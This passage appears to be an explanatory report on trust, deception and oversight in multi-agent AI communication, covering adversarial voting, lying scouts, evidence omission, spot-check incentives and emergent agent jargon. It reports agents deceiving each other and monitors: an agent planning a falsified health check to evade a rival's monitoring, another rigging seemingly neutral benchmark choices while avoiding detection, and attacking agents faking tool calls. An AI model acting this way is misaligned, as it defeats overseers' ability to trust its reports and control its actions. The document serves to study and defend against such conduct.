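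On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, ordinary logistic regression did better than the Bayesian method against the adversaries. Without adversaries, the Bayesian method's calibration error was 1.6 percentage points, compared with 16.0 for the share of votes and 0.6 for a vote whose confidence had been corrected on the same 25 questions.

When two agents were adversaries, discussion weakened the protection that weighted voting provides. The version with one reliability per agent was right 93.3% of the time using only the agents' opening answers, 20 percentage points more than with the full discussion, because the adversaries had talked the honest agent out of right answers.

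Because the program ignores the text, neither eloquence nor an inflated confidence value can directly affect its result. When Stan and Napoletano shuffled all the confidence values, no result changed. This also removes the danger in Prakash's test, where a false label came with a confidence of 0.99.

The drawback is that the program ignores the evidence behind a claim. If an agent with a reliability of 0.2 sends a test result that anyone can reproduce, the program treats its claim as evidence for the opposite. It also gives a guess the same weight as a proof from the same agent. Alqithami's contracts, by contrast, ignore who is speaking and respond only to checked evidence.

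Receivers may sometimes be able to detect a liar without having answers already marked right or wrong. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a Claude model made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody had told the model that a scout might be unreliable, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy on the routing task, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

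However, suspicion can also lead agents to reject true claims. Anthropic also tested groups of four agents on hidden profiles, in which the group has to believe a member whose facts contradict what everyone else thinks. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the right option about 85% of the time, and groups of other models between 17% and 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Anthropic points out that making agents generally more trusting would help with this problem but make them easier to mislead, while making them more sceptical would do the reverse. It is better for the receiver to check the facts behind a claim when it can, because then it doesn't have to decide how far to trust the sender.

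### What an evidence summary can hide

An evidence summary can be false, or it can be true and leave out whatever doesn't fit. Omission is harder to detect.

In the failing-test example, a pass on the commit before X raised the probability that X was the cause from 0.5 to 0.8, because the test would pass there only one time in four if X were not the cause. Suppose the agent was ready to run the test up to four times and report the first pass. If X is not the cause, at least one of four runs will still pass with probability 1 − (3/4)⁴ = 0.68. A receiver that knows the agent's plan should raise the probability only to 0.59. If the receiver also learned that an earlier run had failed, it could rule X out. The summary "the test passes on the commit before X" would be accurate in all of these cases.

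Agents in another Anthropic experiment came up with both falsehoods and selective evidence, although their instructions didn't mention deception. Three copies of a model each had to convert the same program into a different language, and at first none knew about the others. An Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust version falsely identify itself as TypeScript in its health check, an automatic status report, so that a rival's monitoring program would leave it alone.

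In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents settled the conflict with a performance contest. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but favour Rust, and it reminded itself not to be caught choosing them for that reason. The results of such a contest can be genuine, so running it again would confirm them without revealing the bias in the choice of measures.

Different checks are therefore needed for different problems:

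- **Reopening the source** exposes an invented document or quotation. It can also show that two claims rest on the same page. But someone still has to judge whether the passage supports the claim.
- **Rerunning the tool** exposes an invented or altered result. The receiver should run it directly and not ask the sender for a new copy. If results vary at random, one repetition may not be enough, and some actions can't be repeated at all.
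- **Asking for the omitted evidence** means requesting every run, search and document, including those that didn't help the claim. This works best if the software keeps the log, because a sender that hid a failed run can also leave it out of its reply.

Evidence can go missing without intent to deceive. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) summarises an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, into an attack by OpenAI agents on the website Hugging Face. The investigators used other AI agents to analyse the records, but these agents repeatedly omitted evidence, made errors and were overconfident. Major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data. At least 96 of the attackers' transcripts contained successfully faked tool calls, so a tool result in a message does not prove that the tool ran.

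Checking every claim would cancel much of the saving from short messages, but random checks may be enough if lying has consequences. Suppose a sender gains 1 from a false claim that nobody checks and loses 9 from one that somebody does. The sender then loses on average by lying if the receiver checks more than one claim in ten. In general, the share of claims checked must exceed gain/(gain + loss). At present the loss may be close to zero, since Anthropic notes that agents have no reputation to lose and no colleagues who remember them. If an agent that has been caught can return under a new name, the receiver would have to check nearly every claim.

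### Whether people can read the messages

Both formats use ordinary words, so a person can in principle supervise either one. Free text lets the reader follow the reasoning. Claim triples are quicker to scan, and a program can sort them by confidence, which helps when there are many messages. In the incident that METR and Redwood investigated, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Reading them at one minute each would take one person about 29 working weeks.

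Agents may also start writing in ways that outsiders don't understand. In September 2026, the Guardian reported on an experiment at Emergence, a New York AI laboratory, in which agents living together in simulated towns developed their own phrases within days (SmarterArticles, *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language*, 2026). An agent based on an Anthropic model wrote about a paper that had eaten three "cold hands" and become more honest each time. "Cold hands" were independent reviewers, so the agent presumably meant that three reviews had improved the paper. Nobody had told the agents to invent expressions or rewarded them for doing so, according to Baronchelli (2026) in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*.

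The Insider's *ИИ-агенты во время эксперимента придумали собственные «сюрреалистические диалекты» для общения*, a Russian article that draws on Emergence's full report, describes eight towns that each started with ten agents. Most of the towns ran for 16 days. The share of unintelligible messages was 40% in the town with Gemini models, 35% with OpenAI's and 30% with Claude. Language models judged whether a technically trained observer could recover each message's general meaning, so the figures don't measure how much people failed to understand. Emergence cautions that shared jargon isn't in itself a sign that agents are hiding something.

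A fixed format wouldn't necessarily prevent obscure wording. Software that checks the format would accept both "three cold hands" and "three independent reviews" in an evidence field. Structure does help where a field holds something other than prose, because a person who can't understand the summary can still open test run 4312 or see that the sender put its confidence at 0.8.

To check the propositions themselves, a group of agents could regularly show a sample of its claims to an outsider and ask what observation would prove each one false. If the outsider couldn't say, the sender would have to rewrite the claim. A person would be a safer choice than another language model, which might understand a shorthand that people don't.
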